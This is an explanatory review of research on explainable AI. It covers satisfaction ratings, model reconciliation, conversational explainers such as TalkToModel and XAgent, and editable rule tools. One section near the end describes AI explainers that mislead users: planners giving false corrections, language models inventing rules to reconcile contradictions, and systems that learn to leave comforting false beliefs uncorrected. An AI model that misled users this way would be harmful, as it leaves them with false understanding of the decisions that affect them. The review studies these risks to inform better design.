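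All three groups then chose ages for ten new cases without explanations. The informative group was wrong by 2.52 years on average, the placebic group by 3.05 and the group without explanations by 2.87. Placebic explanations were therefore no more helpful than none. The informative group's average error was significantly smaller than the placebic group's, but not significantly smaller than that of the group without explanations. The informative group did earn significantly larger bonuses for accuracy than either other group.

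Shymanski and colleagues conclude that people found the placebic and informative explanations equally satisfying. Their results support this for only one of three measures, satisfaction with the AI agent, which averaged responses to three statements, two of them about enjoying the agent or the collaboration. On satisfaction with the practice session and on how much the explanations seemed to help, the two groups did not differ significantly, but the data were also insufficient to show that they were equal. People who received placebic explanations were no more satisfied with the practice than people who received none, although the researchers had expected them to be. The study gives little support to the idea that receiving any explanation at all satisfies people more than receiving none.

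Two of the ratings did correlate with performance. People who made smaller errors in the test were more satisfied with the practice session (correlation with error −0.39) and thought the explanations had helped more (−0.32). Satisfaction with the agent had no significant relationship with error. But participants answered the survey after seeing their test errors and bonuses, so those who had done well may have concluded from their results that the practice was good. A bank that surveyed its officers before they had seen any results might get less informative ratings.

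Earlier studies of placebic explanations also disagree. Shymanski and colleagues cite one in which placebic explanations increased trust in a diet recommender as much as real ones did. In another study they cite, people shown meaningless highlighting on images differed in confidence from people shown meaningful highlighting. People can sometimes tell when an explanation is empty, perhaps more easily when they can see what it should have pointed to.

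### Useful explanations that people dislike

Satisfaction can also be low when an explanation does no worse than one that people prefer. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, gave 127 people an imaginary app that predicted whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving, from details such as weight, sex and units drunk. Participants guessed the app's verdict in 40 cases and saw the right answer after each one, along with one of three messages, depending on their group:

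- a counterfactual explanation: if John had drunk 3 units instead of 4, he would have been under the limit;
- a causal explanation: John is over the limit because he drank 4 units;
- the verdict alone: John is over the limit.

They then predicted 40 more verdicts without feedback or explanations, and filled in the Explanation Satisfaction Scale and a trust scale.

| Message | Correct predictions, both phases | Satisfaction (out of 40) | Trust (out of 40) |
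|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.83 | 26.15 |
| Causal | 61.4% | 22.79 | 20.21 |
| Verdict alone | 59.0% | 25.86 | 23.12 |

The counterfactual group predicted significantly better than the group that saw the verdict alone. The causal group fell between them and did not differ significantly from either. Yet people were significantly more satisfied with counterfactual explanations than with causal ones, by about five points. Choosing between the two by satisfaction would clearly favor counterfactual explanations, even though the evidence that they taught people more than causal ones is weak.

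The group that saw only the verdict got a message that repeated what the feedback had already shown, so the message was in effect a placebo. This group's average satisfaction was about two points below that of the counterfactual group, and the difference was not significant.

People may have had a sensible reason for disliking the causal explanations. "Because he drank 4 units" leaves out whether 3 would have been acceptable, which someone deciding on another drink needs to know. Their low satisfaction may have reflected a gap in the explanation, even though the gap made little measurable difference to how well they predicted verdicts.

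### What satisfaction ratings are good for

The best case for measuring satisfaction is that understanding tests show only whether people learned what the researchers chose to test, and users may need something else. Wijekoon and colleagues give the example of an imaginary manager, Jane, at a motor insurance company whose AI calculates quotes. Her sales staff complain that they can't justify the quotes to customers. When she gives them the XEQ scale, they give low marks to the item about completing their task. She adds another kind of explanation for them, and their scores improve. A prediction test might have missed the problem, because the staff could have been good at predicting quotes but still unable to justify them to customers.

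For this purpose, the answers to individual items are more useful than the total, because Jane can't tell from a score of 60 out of 90 what to change. She would learn more by combining the scale with the curiosity checklist, which records what people wanted to know. The scale then shows whether they feel they found out.

Satisfaction may also show whether people will keep using an explanation, since they will probably return to explanations they like. This matters because people learn nothing from an explanation they don't open, and many participants in Mertes and colleagues' study of forged documents never opened theirs. But neither Hoffman and colleagues nor Wijekoon and colleagues tracked whether higher ratings led to more use, so this part of the defence still needs evidence. Researchers could test it by recording how often officers open an explanation in the months after they rate it.

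Users can report only the gaps they notice, and the people who misread Alex's charts rarely noticed any. Experts may notice more. Shymanski and colleagues limit their conclusions to people who know little about pensions or machine learning, and they cite evidence that satisfaction ratings from people who know the subject are more informative.

These limits matter more when scores have consequences. Wijekoon and colleagues plan to collect XEQ ratings for over 100 systems and grade new systems against those ratings, from "excellent" to "bad". They suggest that regulators could use the scores. A bank that wanted a better grade could make its explanations more informative or more reassuring. Making them more reassuring is probably easier, and it would raise the bank's score on the items about confidence and trust.

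Researchers can reduce the problem by asking people to rate their understanding twice, once before a prediction test and again after they see their results. In Chromik and colleagues' online group, the average rating fell from 4.61 to 3.64. People whose ratings stay about the same are more likely to have learned something from the explanation than people whose ratings drop sharply. The comparison requires only one extra question.

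## Choosing what to explain from what the user already believes

A loan officer may have several false beliefs about the bank's system, and correcting all of them could take more time than she is willing to spend. Model reconciliation is a method of choosing which ones to correct. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues proposed it in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017) for planners, programs that work out a sequence of actions to reach a goal. They objected that earlier planners justified their plans from their own information, as though the user shared it.

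### Two models and the corrections between them

The system has a model of the situation, M_R (R for robot), and the user has another, M_H (H for human). The system picks whatever is best under M_R, and the user needs an explanation if something else looks better under M_H. An explanation is a set of corrections, E, all of them true according to M_R. It works if the system's choice is also best under M_H + E. If cost(π, M) is the cost of choice π according to model M, then for every alternative π′:

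cost(π, M_R) ≤ cost(π′, M_R)

cost(π, M_H + E) ≤ cost(π′, M_H + E)

Suppose a navigation app looks for the fastest route into town and sends a driver through a tunnel.

| | App's model (M_R) | Driver's model (M_H) |
|---|---|---|
| Tunnel | 12 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Bridge | Shut | Open, 7 minutes |
| Ring road | 15 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Tunnel toll | 2 euros | 3 euros |

The driver expected to take the bridge. What the driver expects after an explanation depends on which corrections the app gives:

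| Corrections | Fastest route according to the driver |
|---|---|
| None | Bridge, 7 minutes |
| Bridge only | Ring road, 10 minutes |
| Ring road only | Bridge, 7 minutes |
| Bridge and ring road | Tunnel, 12 minutes |

Correcting the driver's belief about the toll as well would change nothing, because the app compares only times. The smallest set of corrections that works therefore covers just the bridge and the ring road. A driver who already knows that the bridge is shut needs only the correction about the ring road. Chakraborti and colleagues call the smallest set a minimally complete explanation. It can leave many of the user's other false beliefs in place.

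Such an explanation can stop working when the user learns something else that is true. Suppose the 12 minutes in the tunnel consist of 6 minutes of queuing and 6 of driving, but the driver believes they are 2 and 10. The total is right, so the same two corrections are enough. Then the driver hears on the radio that the queue takes 6 minutes, expects the tunnel to take 16, and prefers the ring road at 15. The app could prevent this with a third correction, that driving through the tunnel takes only 6 minutes. The driver would then expect the tunnel to take 8 minutes before the radio report and 12 after it, and would prefer it both times. The smallest explanation that no further true fact can overturn is called minimally monotonic. In this case, the third correction makes the driver's estimate for the tunnel less accurate until the radio report.

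How many corrections the method can leave out depends on how many of the user's mistakes affect the choice. Chakraborti and colleagues created imaginary users by deleting parts of a planner's model at random. In a block-stacking problem with ten differences between the user's model and the planner's, the smallest explanation needed two or three corrections. In a delivery problem with five differences, it needed four or five. Finding the smallest set of corrections can be slow, since ten differences allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets. On one problem the search took 18 seconds with three differences and nearly two hours with ten.

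The app example clarifies two steps of the argument for interactive explanation. Step 2, that what people take from an explanation depends on their beliefs, clearly holds. After hearing about the ring road, one driver accepts the tunnel but the other still expects the bridge. Step 4, that no fixed explanation suits everyone, is false if "suits" only means "works". The app could give every driver both corrections, and all of them would accept the tunnel. A list of every difference between M_H and M_R always works, because it turns M_H into M_R. Step 4 therefore needs the premise that unnecessary information does harm, by taking up time or hiding what matters. That is plausible for real readers, since people in the music study received a full list of the recommender's inputs and still assumed it used others.

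### Do people explain this way?

In an empirical study also titled *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) had 22 people explain a rescue robot's routes to a teammate by marking corrections on the teammate's outdated map of the building. The 12 who could mark as much as they liked mostly corrected every error on the map, while the 10 asked to use as little information as possible mostly gave the smallest set of corrections that explained the route. Some people also added notes comparing the route's cost with that of alternatives, which a list of corrections leaves out.

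Another 27 people judged whether the robot's routes were the best available. They earned 50 points for a right answer, lost 20 for a wrong one and lost 5 for requesting an explanation. Most of those who requested an explanation then judged correctly. So did most people who saw every difference between the maps, so the study does not show that selecting corrections improved anyone's judgement. It also did not test the hardest part of the method, working out what a user believes, because the researchers had supplied each participant's map of the building.

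### When the system is unsure what the user believes

An app rarely has enough information to identify which kind of driver is using it. If k of the driver's beliefs are uncertain, and each could be present or absent, there are 2ᵏ possible versions of M_H. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a book on planners that work with people, defines the robustness of an explanation as the total probability of the versions in which it works. Suppose 60% of drivers know that the bridge is shut, and all of them underestimate the ring road. Mentioning only the ring road has a robustness of 0.6, and giving both corrections has a robustness of 1.

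Alternatively, the app could ask about the bridge first and then give one correction or two. This is the formal version of step 5, that interaction lets a system find out what a user believes and respond. Giving everyone both corrections takes two statements. If a question takes as much of the driver's time as q statements, asking first takes on average

q + 1 + 0.4 = q + 1.4 statements,

which is shorter only if q is less than 0.6. A question about the bridge probably takes about as long as the news that it is shut, so asking isn't worthwhile. Some questions even give the answer away. In one of the book's examples, a robot asks its commander whether she is aware that a path has collapsed, which tells her that it has.

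The case for dialogue is strongest when beliefs come in clusters, because one answer can then reveal many of them. Say ten roads have changed since January, and half of drivers have been in town since then and know about all ten. Asking whether the driver has visited recently would save five statements on average, at the expense of one added question. The office staff's theories of the door display were clustered in this way. Asking each of them "Who sets the colour?" would have identified the person who believed in the remote control, and the false expectations that came with that belief.

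These calculations assume that people answer correctly. A driver who wrongly claims to know about the roadworks will receive too little explanation, and people often overestimate what they know. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024) lets the system be more or less confident about what the user believes. This could allow for an unreliable answer if someone can estimate how unreliable it is.

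### Letting the user object

A system can also begin with no model of the user and wait for objections. *Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues* (Vasileiou, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) sets out rules for this kind of dialogue. The user opens with a query, and the system supports its decision with an argument, meaning a set of consistent premises from which the decision follows. Either side may then refute the other with an argument whose premises conflict with the other's. The dialogue ends when the user signals that they understand, whether or not they agree.

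With the navigation app, the driver might ask why it chose the tunnel, and the app would answer that no open route is faster. The driver would object that the bridge takes 7 minutes, and the app would reply that it is shut. The driver would then bring up the ring road, and the app would reply that it takes 15 minutes. The driver would get exactly the smallest explanation, with no mention of the toll, even though the app started without knowing M_H.

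Vasileiou and colleagues prove that whenever a dialogue ends this way, the system's decision follows from the user's updated beliefs. The proof assumes that users adopt the system's premises, drop any beliefs that conflict with them and draw every logical consequence, but real users resist correction, as the property professionals did.

In 62 of 64 simulated settings, the dialogues brought the two sets of beliefs closer together than a single explanation did. This is partly because the dialogues conveyed more, and a single explanation designed to include as little as possible will score badly on a measure that rewards shared beliefs. With the largest sets of beliefs, the dialogues ran to as many as 556 moves, which no human user would tolerate.

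Vasileiou and colleagues also ran a study in which 97 participants tried to find out why Roomie, an imaginary cleaning robot, was offline. One group read a single explanation based on what the researchers assumed participants knew from the introduction. The other group chose from a set of questions and could stop at any time. Everyone then took a four-question multiple-choice test.

| Group | People | Correct answers (out of 4) | Satisfaction (out of 5) |
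|---|---|---|---|
| Single explanation | 49 | 0.30 | 2.94 |
| Dialogue, all | 48 | 2.60 | 3.57 |
| Dialogue, one question asked | 11 | 1.18 | 3.09 |
| Dialogue, more than one question asked | 37 | 3.02 | 3.74 |

The gap is large, but each question had four options, so guessing would give an average score of 1. The group with the single explanation scored much lower than that, so the explanation probably pointed them to wrong answers. The test covered four separate faults, including an expired licence and an outdated app, and the single explanation apparently did not cover them all. The result may show only that people who receive more facts can answer more questions. A fairer comparison would have given the single-explanation group the same facts in one block of text.

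### Where the method runs into difficulty

M_H and M_R can be compared only if they are in the same form. In 2017, Chakraborti and colleagues assumed that the user's model was available in the planner's programming language. A driver may instead believe that the tunnel is "always a nightmare", which doesn't correspond to any entry in the app's model. Observing users does not solve the problem either. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* points out that people's behaviour reveals how they see the task, which can differ from how they think the robot sees it. An officer's past lending decisions show how she judges applicants, but not how she thinks the bank's system judges them.

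One way around this is to use the user's question. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) treats a question such as "why not the ring road?" as an extra constraint on the problem. The app would plan again with the ring road compulsory and show that the trip takes 15 minutes. This corrects the driver's mistake without the app having to find out that the driver believed it would take 10. But it depends on the driver asking about the right alternative.

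The method also assumes that users reason as well as the planner. In the 2018 study, participants sometimes saw a route that was already the best one on their own map, so by definition there was nothing to explain. They still asked for an explanation about a third of the time. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute this to the penalties for wrong answers and the effort of comparing routes. Correcting these participants' beliefs would not have helped, but showing them why a particular alternative was longer might have. The number of corrections is also not a reliable guide to how easy an explanation is. Several sets of corrections can be equally small, and the survey *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) reports that users value such sets differently even when they are formally equivalent.

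A system can't always establish which plan is best. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) deals with systems that combine discrete actions with continuous change, such as a battery running down. No algorithm can find the best plan for every problem of this kind, and the work questions whether explanations need optimal plans. It might be enough, for example, to show that the plan works and is better than the one the user had in mind.

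The bank's neural network poses a different difficulty because it contains numerical weights, none of which is a fact like "the bridge is shut" that someone could add to Alex's beliefs. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* describes a way to build a list of facts for a system that has none, with the video game Montezuma's Revenge as an example. Users name concepts that matter to them, such as having a skull immediately to the left, and give examples of game states with and without each one. The researchers train a classifier to recognise each concept, then run the game many times to see which concepts are present whenever an action succeeds. If a user asks why the character did not walk left, the system can answer that walking left works only when there is no skull there.

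When the user's concepts can't explain why an action failed, the system can show a state where the action succeeds and ask the user what is different. But the book identifies no general method for teaching users a concept they lack, and a network may well rely on patterns that nobody has a word for.

The book also treats LIME, a method that approximates a model near one case with a simple linear formula, as a special case of model reconciliation in which M_H is empty. Alex's feature importance chart could be described the same way. Both give every user the same explanation, regardless of what that user already believes.

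### Whether language models can tell what a user knows

Language models make it easier for users to express their beliefs by letting them use ordinary words. An expert interviewed for *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) called personalisation in explainable AI "virtually non-existent". Generative AI, by contrast, the expert said, can explain something as if to a five-year-old or in technical formulas.

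But writing for a given level is different from finding out what someone believes. For *ELI-Why* (2025), researchers told language models to write for one of three education levels and to leave out greetings and ornamental words, so that the explanations would differ in the knowledge they assumed and not merely in tone. *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose* (2026) notes that earlier evaluations required one correct level, which suits a system that decides for the user. It tests whether models can produce explanations at a range of levels for users to choose from. The system then doesn't have to guess a user's level, but two drivers with the same education can still disagree about whether the bridge is open.

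Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, infer specific beliefs from the user's question. Their robot is an arm on a wheelchair that helps people with severe motor impairments. Someone who asks why it can't grasp the greenish cup presumably thinks that it has detected such a cup. A language model picks out the action and the object in the question, then makes up to four checks:

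1. Is this kind of object in the robot's database?
2. Can the robot in fact do this now, so that there is nothing to explain?
3. Has it detected the object in the room?
4. Is an unmet condition blocking the action, such as needing to pick up a bottle before pouring from it?

The same check finds the mismatch and produces the explanation. The user can also object, for instance that a drawer is closed when the robot's records list it as open, and the software will change the records. The robot's model, M_R, can be wrong, and the original method would then have passed its errors on to the user. However, a mistaken user could now give the robot a false belief.

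This method finds only beliefs that show up in a question. *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (Moorman, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the robot also start a conversation whenever a person does something it did not predict. A language model would work out whether the person or the robot lacks a fact, and the person would repeat any correction back to the robot. In the planned experiment, about hosting a dinner party, both would start with true but incomplete information, so the experiment could show whether the method fills gaps but not whether it removes false beliefs.

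A more direct test of step 5 would check the system's guesses about the user. Kaur and colleagues suggested that an AI could learn how someone does a task by predicting their answers and letting them correct it. A bank could adapt this by having a language model talk to an officer and then predict the score she expects each applicant to receive. If its predictions were no better than those based on the average officer, it would have gained nothing useful about her in particular from the conversation.

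### Explanations that leave false beliefs alone

Choosing explanations to fit what users believe can leave false beliefs in place, even when every correction is true. A driver might think that the bridge is open and that the ring road takes 20 minutes, when the bridge is shut and the ring road takes 15. Learning that the bridge is shut is enough to make the tunnel look best, so the smallest explanation omits the ring road. If the tunnel slows to 18 minutes the next day, the driver will still take it, although the ring road would be faster. The smallest explanation can even be empty, as it is for an applicant who correctly expects a refusal but wrongly thinks the bank refuses everyone under 30. The method doesn't correct that belief because the applicant already predicts the right result.

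A more robust explanation can have the same fault. In an example from Chakraborti and colleagues, a robot must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before moving, or it may topple. Tucking in the arm also lowers the torso, but the user knows none of this. The minimally monotonic explanation is that the torso must be low and that tucking in the arm lowers it. This justifies the plan whatever else the user learns, but the user could reasonably conclude that lowering the torso with the arm outstretched is just as safe.

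*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* acknowledges that asking users what they know in order to tell them less could count as lying by omission. Chakraborti and colleagues noted that a planner could also deceive people outright if its corrections didn't have to be true, and language models can easily produce false explanations. *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (2026) gave 13 models pairs of seemingly contradictory statements and asked for explanations that would make them compatible. An explanation succeeded if a judge model found that the second statement followed from the first together with the explanation. If a driver insisted that the bridge was open, an app could meet that standard by inventing a rule that only buses may use it today. The models had clear limitations at this task, and longer reasoning was associated with less success, but a model that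 improved at it would not necessarily become more truthful.

Systems that learn from users' reactions may drift towards such explanations without anyone intending it. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* suggests that when M_H is unknown, a system could learn from past users which messages make a plan seem reasonable. *LikeBench* (2025) measures how well an assistant adapts to a user's knowledge partly by whether it explains things at a level the user likes. Its scoring guide rewards filling gaps in the user's knowledge, but an assistant could also earn a good rating by not correcting a mistaken belief the user is comfortable with. Sevastjanova and El-Assady argue that an explanation that matches what the user already believes leads to a truthful understanding only if it is also faithful to the model.

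One safeguard would be to require that E leave the user in agreement with the system across a set of cases the user is likely to face, not just about one choice. If the set included a day when the tunnel takes 18 minutes, the app would have to correct the driver's belief about the ring road. If the set included applicants of different ages, the bank would have to correct the belief that it refuses everyone under 30. The explanations would be longer, and someone would have to decide which cases belong in the set.

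## How interactive and conversational explanation works

The writer of a printed explanation has to decide in advance how much to include, but someone explaining in conversation can start with a short answer and let the listener ask for more. Miller argues that people's everyday explanations work this way, and that AI explanations will often have to be interactive too, if only because a user may not accept the first one.

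### Explanation as conversation

Miller draws on the psychologist Denis Hilton, who held that a good explanation follows the rules of any cooperative conversation. The philosopher Paul Grice summarised those rules in four maxims: say only what you have good reason to believe, say as much as the listener needs and no more, keep to the point, and be clear. An explainer who follows them leaves out causes that the listener already knows.

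People do seem to explain this way. Slugoski and colleagues gave participants a police report about George, who faced an assault charge after a school fight, and asked them to explain the assault to someone else. Some participants believed the listener already knew about George, and others believed the listener knew about the circumstances of the fight. Participants tended to pick a cause they thought the listener didn't know.

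Saying too much can also mislead. Tetlock and Boettger asked people to predict the grades of a student who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Adding irrelevant facts about the student made the predictions less extreme. In a later study, Tetlock and colleagues told some participants that the facts had been selected at random, and the effect disappeared. People had apparently assumed that anything they were told must matter. This supports the premise, needed for step 4 of the argument for interactive explanation, that unnecessary information does harm. If the bank's letter covers all six features at equal length, Alex may give the minor ones more weight than they deserve.

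Rohlfing and colleagues (2020), in *Explanation as a social practice*, propose that explainer and listener build an understanding together. They object to calling an explanation complete because it accurately describes a system's internals, a standard that a printout of every weight in the bank's network would meet. They describe the explainer's part with two terms from research on teaching, monitoring and scaffolding. *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues* (2025) describes monitoring as asking questions to find out what the listener has and hasn't understood, and scaffolding as adjusting the amount of help accordingly. This is a demanding version of step 5, because a system could answer every question correctly without doing either.

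### The moves in an explanation dialogue

Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *A Grounded Interaction Protocol for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, looked for the structure of such exchanges in 398 real ones. Their transcripts came from journalists' interviews, Supreme Court hearings, question-and-answer sessions on Reddit, and conversations with chatbots. They labelled each part by hand and worked out which kinds of remark follow which. At Alex's bank, the main moves would look like this:

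| Move | Example |
|---|---|
| Question | Alex asks why the score is 31 |
| Clarifying question | The explainer asks whether Alex wants the causes or a way to improve |
| Explanation | The explainer names the late payments |
| Follow-up | Alex asks how much they mattered |
| Challenge | Alex objects that the payments were on time |
| Acknowledgement | Alex accepts the answer |

A challenge starts a short argument within the explanation. The explanation can resume once one side concedes or the other has replied. Madumal and colleagues found arguments in most kinds of conversation between people, but hardly any in the conversations with chatbots.

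A study tested the model with 14 people who played Ticket to Ride, a game about building railway routes. Software predicted each opponent's plans from the opponent's moves and eye movements, and a hidden person, acting as the assistant, put the predictions into words. In one exchange, a player rejected a prediction because the opponent was heading for El Paso, and the assistant agreed that the opponent's gaze had moved there. The model fitted 96 of the 101 dialogues. But the hidden person was following the model, so that person's side of each conversation fitted by design, and the study did not measure whether players understood the predictions any better.

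Miller describes a further step that the philosopher Douglas Walton had proposed, an examination in which the explainer follows an explanation with new questions that require the listener to use what they have learned. Walton's reason was that someone can repeat an explanation without understanding it. He also included a rule for giving up when repeated explanations fail. Madumal and colleagues found no such examination in their transcripts, where listeners only indicated that they had understood.

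People overestimate how much they understand, so an explainer should check their understanding, even though a design copied from natural conversation would leave this step out. After showing Alex the feature importance chart, an explainer could ask whether another loan would raise the score. If Alex said yes, it could point out that the chart doesn't show whether a loan would raise or lower the score, and offer the ICE curve for loans.

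### What the user can control

Miller points out that questions and answers need not be verbal, because a user can ask something by manipulating a picture. Interactive explanations differ in what they let the user do and in how much those actions reveal about the user's beliefs.

| What the user does | Example at the bank | What this may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses an explanation | Alex opens the counterfactual on a dashboard | What Alex wants to know |
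| Changes an input | Alex moves a slider to add a loan | Which change Alex thinks might help |
| Edits the explanation | An officer adds a rule about self-employed applicants | How she thinks the system should decide |
| Asks in words | Alex asks why having so few loans lowered the score | A belief that it did, which may be false |

In a 2023 review, Bertrand and colleagues divided interactive explanations into selective, mutable and dialogic types, which roughly correspond to choosing, changing inputs and conversing.

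A slider can correct a user's false belief even when nobody knows the user holds it. If Alex thinks another loan would help, Alex can add one and see whether it does. But Alex has to think of trying this, and someone who feels sure of the answer may not bother. An edit is more explicit because the user states a whole rule. However, like an officer's past lending decisions, the edit shows how the user would judge applicants, not how the user thinks the system judges them.

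### Editing the explanation

In 2015, Kulesza and colleagues introduced explanatory debugging, in which the system explains each prediction and the user explains any corrections back to it. Their prototype sorted messages by topic and showed which words counted towards each decision. Users could change how much a word counted, whereas a conventional system would only have let them relabel messages. Users of the prototype understood it 52% better than users of a conventional system understood theirs, and corrected its mistakes up to twice as efficiently.

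Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Editable XAI*, extended the idea to neural networks. Their tool, CoExplain, approximates a network with a decision tree, which the user sees as a flow chart of rules and can rewrite. It then turns the rewritten rules back into a network. Suppose an officer writes that the bank should refuse anyone who pays on time less than 90% of the time and has more than five loans. The new network has a unit for each condition, with a value close to 1 if the condition holds and close to 0 if it doesn't. If the values are p and q, a further unit combines them:

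p and q = max(0, p + q − 1)

This is 1 only when both conditions hold. If two separate rules lead to the same decision, the network adds their values and caps the total:

p or q = min(1, p + q)

The network starts out following the officer's rules, but engineers can train it on data like any other network. CoExplain uses this training to suggest improvements to the rules. It can either adjust the thresholds alone, perhaps from 90% to 87%, or reorganise the rules. The officer can accept some suggestions and refuse others, and two sliders control how far the new rules may depart from hers.

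Chen and colleagues tested three versions of the tool on 43 students, who predicted an AI's output about people's incomes, house prices and heart disease. One group could only read the rules, one could edit them without suggestions, and one could edit them with suggestions from CoExplain. Everyone first studied guideline rules. The researchers had derived these from different data than the AI's so that they would conflict with the AI.

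| Result | Read only | Edit alone | Edit with suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions, incomes | 77.1% | 87.5% | 91.9% |
| Correct predictions, house prices | 61.9% | 89.6% | 87.6% |
| Correct predictions, heart disease | 74.4% | 92.8% | 93.9% |
| AI's accuracy on its original data | 78.9% | 59.8% | 69.9% |
| AI's accuracy on the guideline data | 49.5% | 71.4% | 75.7% |

The table includes only predictions that people made while they could see the rules. Chen and colleagues attribute the editors' better results to active learning, since people tend to remember what they have produced themselves. One editor said, "I know the rule well because I created it." A simpler explanation is that the editors were predicting an AI that their own rules had shaped, while the readers were predicting one that conflicted with what they had just studied.

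A user's mental model can come to fit an AI system better because the user learns how the system works, or because the system changes to match what the user already believed. To distinguish these causes, researchers could give the rules each user has finished editing to a second person who can only read them, then compare how well the two people predict the same AI.

An officer who can edit the bank's network could correct it after noticing that it scores self-employed applicants too low. But an officer with a mistaken belief could build that belief into the network too, and the table shows that editing can lower accuracy on the original data. CoExplain's suggestions recovered about half of that loss and cut the average editing time from 7.2 minutes to 3.4.

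### Inside a conversational explainer

TalkToModel is the best-known system that answers typed questions about another AI. Slack, Krishna and colleagues present it in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (2022). It works with any model that classifies the rows of a table. In one example, a user of a diabetes model asks what the model predicts for patients over 30, and how those predictions would change if the patients' body mass index (BMI) rose by 10. TalkToModel answers in four steps.

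1. **It translates the question into commands.** A language model turns the words into a small programming language. Here the commands are to select patients over 30, add 10 to their BMI and run the predictions.
2. **It chooses a method.** A request for predictions needs no choice, but several methods can answer a question about which features matter.
3. **It runs the commands on the model.** The diabetes model predicts diabetes for 53.2% of these patients as they are, and for 69.9% with the higher BMI.
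4. **It puts the results into words.** Each command has a template with gaps for the numbers.

To prepare for the first step, Slack and colleagues wrote typical questions with gaps in them, along with the commands each question should produce. The software fills the gaps with names and values from the user's data, which gives 20,000 to 40,000 examples for training the language model. At each point in its output, the language model can produce only a continuation that the command grammar allows. Two further commands look up the previous selection and the previous operation, so a user can ask a follow-up question about "these people".

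In the second step, TalkToModel compares SHAP with several versions of LIME, another way of scoring features. It makes small random changes to the features that a method ranks highest and measures how much the prediction moves. For a set of features S,

F(S) = average of |prediction − prediction after small changes to S|

A method's score is the sum of F for its top feature, F for its top two features, and so on up to half the features. For Alex, who has six features, the sum has three terms. A method with terms of 2, 3 and 4 points scores 9 and beats a method with terms of 1, 3 and 4, which scores 8.

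This spares users a choice that few could make well, but it favours one meaning of "matters". A method does well on the test if it finds the features to which the score is most sensitive. A SHAP contribution instead measures how far Alex's present value for a feature moved the score from the average. The score can be very sensitive to a feature that contributed little, or the reverse, so the test may reject a SHAP ranking that correctly answers the question Alex asked.

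One command searches for patterns in the model's errors, which could help a user find its error boundary. In the diabetes example, it found a group of 53 patients over 30 for whom the model was wrong 62.3% of the time. It also found a group for whom the model was always wrong, but this group had only two patients.

### TalkToModel and a dashboard

Slack and colleagues compared TalkToModel with a popular explanation dashboard. The participants were 45 health workers, nearly all with no training in machine learning, and 13 people with graduate-level training. Each person answered ten multiple-choice questions about the diabetes model, five using TalkToModel and five using the dashboard.

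| Group and tool | Questions attempted | Correct, of those attempted |
|---|---|---|
| Health workers, dashboard | 74.7% | 66.1% |
| Health workers, TalkToModel | 86.2% | 91.8% |
| Machine-learning group, dashboard | 73.8% | 62.5% |
| Machine-learning group, TalkToModel | 93.9% | 100% |

If unattempted questions count as wrong, the health workers got about 79% right with TalkToModel and 49% with the dashboard. Across both groups, the median time per question was 76 seconds with TalkToModel and 159 seconds with the dashboard.

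The study's questions suited a conversational system. One was whether glucose was more important than age for the prediction about patient 49, which a participant could type almost word for word. To answer it with the dashboard, they had to find the right tab, select the patient and read off the ranking. Two questions of this kind produced nearly half of the health workers' mistakes with the dashboard. The study therefore shows that conversation can be a quick way to look up facts about a model, but it did not test what people believed about the model afterwards or whether they could predict its output without help.

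People's preferences were less one-sided than their scores. Of the health workers, 73% said they would be more likely to use TalkToModel than the dashboard in future. Only 7 of the 13 people with machine-learning training said the same, although none of them had made a mistake using TalkToModel. One preferred to look at the data and reach a conclusion independently.

TalkToModel also shows that a conversational explainer can be useful even when it is far from the theory. It stores which patients the user asked about, but it keeps no record of what the user believes and never checks whether they have understood. It lets users steer, as the argument's conclusion requires, but does not do what step 5 describes.

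### Explainers built on larger language models

Fixed templates are reliable but stilted. *XAgent* (Nguyen, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2024) keeps them but uses Llama 2, a general-purpose language model, to improve the wording. The system matches the user's question to the nearest known question, runs the corresponding explanation method and fills in a template. Llama 2 then rewrites the result, with instructions not to add or omit anything. If no known question matches well, the system suggests the five closest. If the user's question lacks a detail, such as which feature they mean, the system asks for it.

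More recent language models can do the translation themselves through tool calling. The developer gives the model a description of each function, such as one that returns the SHAP contributions for an applicant. The model replies with the name of a function and the inputs for it, ordinary software runs the function, and the model uses the result in its answer or makes another call. If Alex asks how to reach 50 without closing any accounts, the model could request a counterfactual that keeps the number of accounts the same. The developer doesn't need tens of thousands of training examples, and the model can combine functions in ways that nobody planned.

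The drawback of a language model that calls tools is less control over its replies. TalkToModel's replies contain only what its commands returned, but a language model can also answer without calling a tool, and the user may not be able to tell. XAgent deliberately has Llama 2 answer questions about terminology this way, from its own training. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that Llama 2 may make things up, but prefer an inaccurate answer to none.

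### When a chatbot explains itself

All these systems explain a separate model, which they can run to check how it behaves. A chatbot asked why it gave a particular answer normally runs no such check. It generates the explanation as it generates any other text, so the explanation may not match the process that produced the original answer.

*Explanations as Dialogues* (Mathur and Desai, 2026) gives the example of David, who is planning a weekend away. A travel assistant recommends a destination and, when he asks why, replies that he had mentioned a child and said he liked the outdoors. David cannot tell from the reply whether this was the real reason or a plausible one the assistant put together afterwards from what he had said.

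He could find out more by starting again without mentioning the child. He would need to do this several times, because chatbots' answers vary. If he kept getting the same recommendation, the child probably had little to do with it. A developer could automate this, which would make the chatbot's self-explanation more like TalkToModel's, with a claim about what would have happened and a test to back it up.

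Experiments have given conflicting results on how much such self-explanations help people predict what a chatbot will do, and Hong and Roth's participants gained much more confidence than accuracy from them. A bank that wants to explain its scoring network should not simply paste Alex's record into a chatbot and ask why someone like this might score 31. The reply would be a guess about a system other than the chatbot, and it could sound as good as a real explanation.

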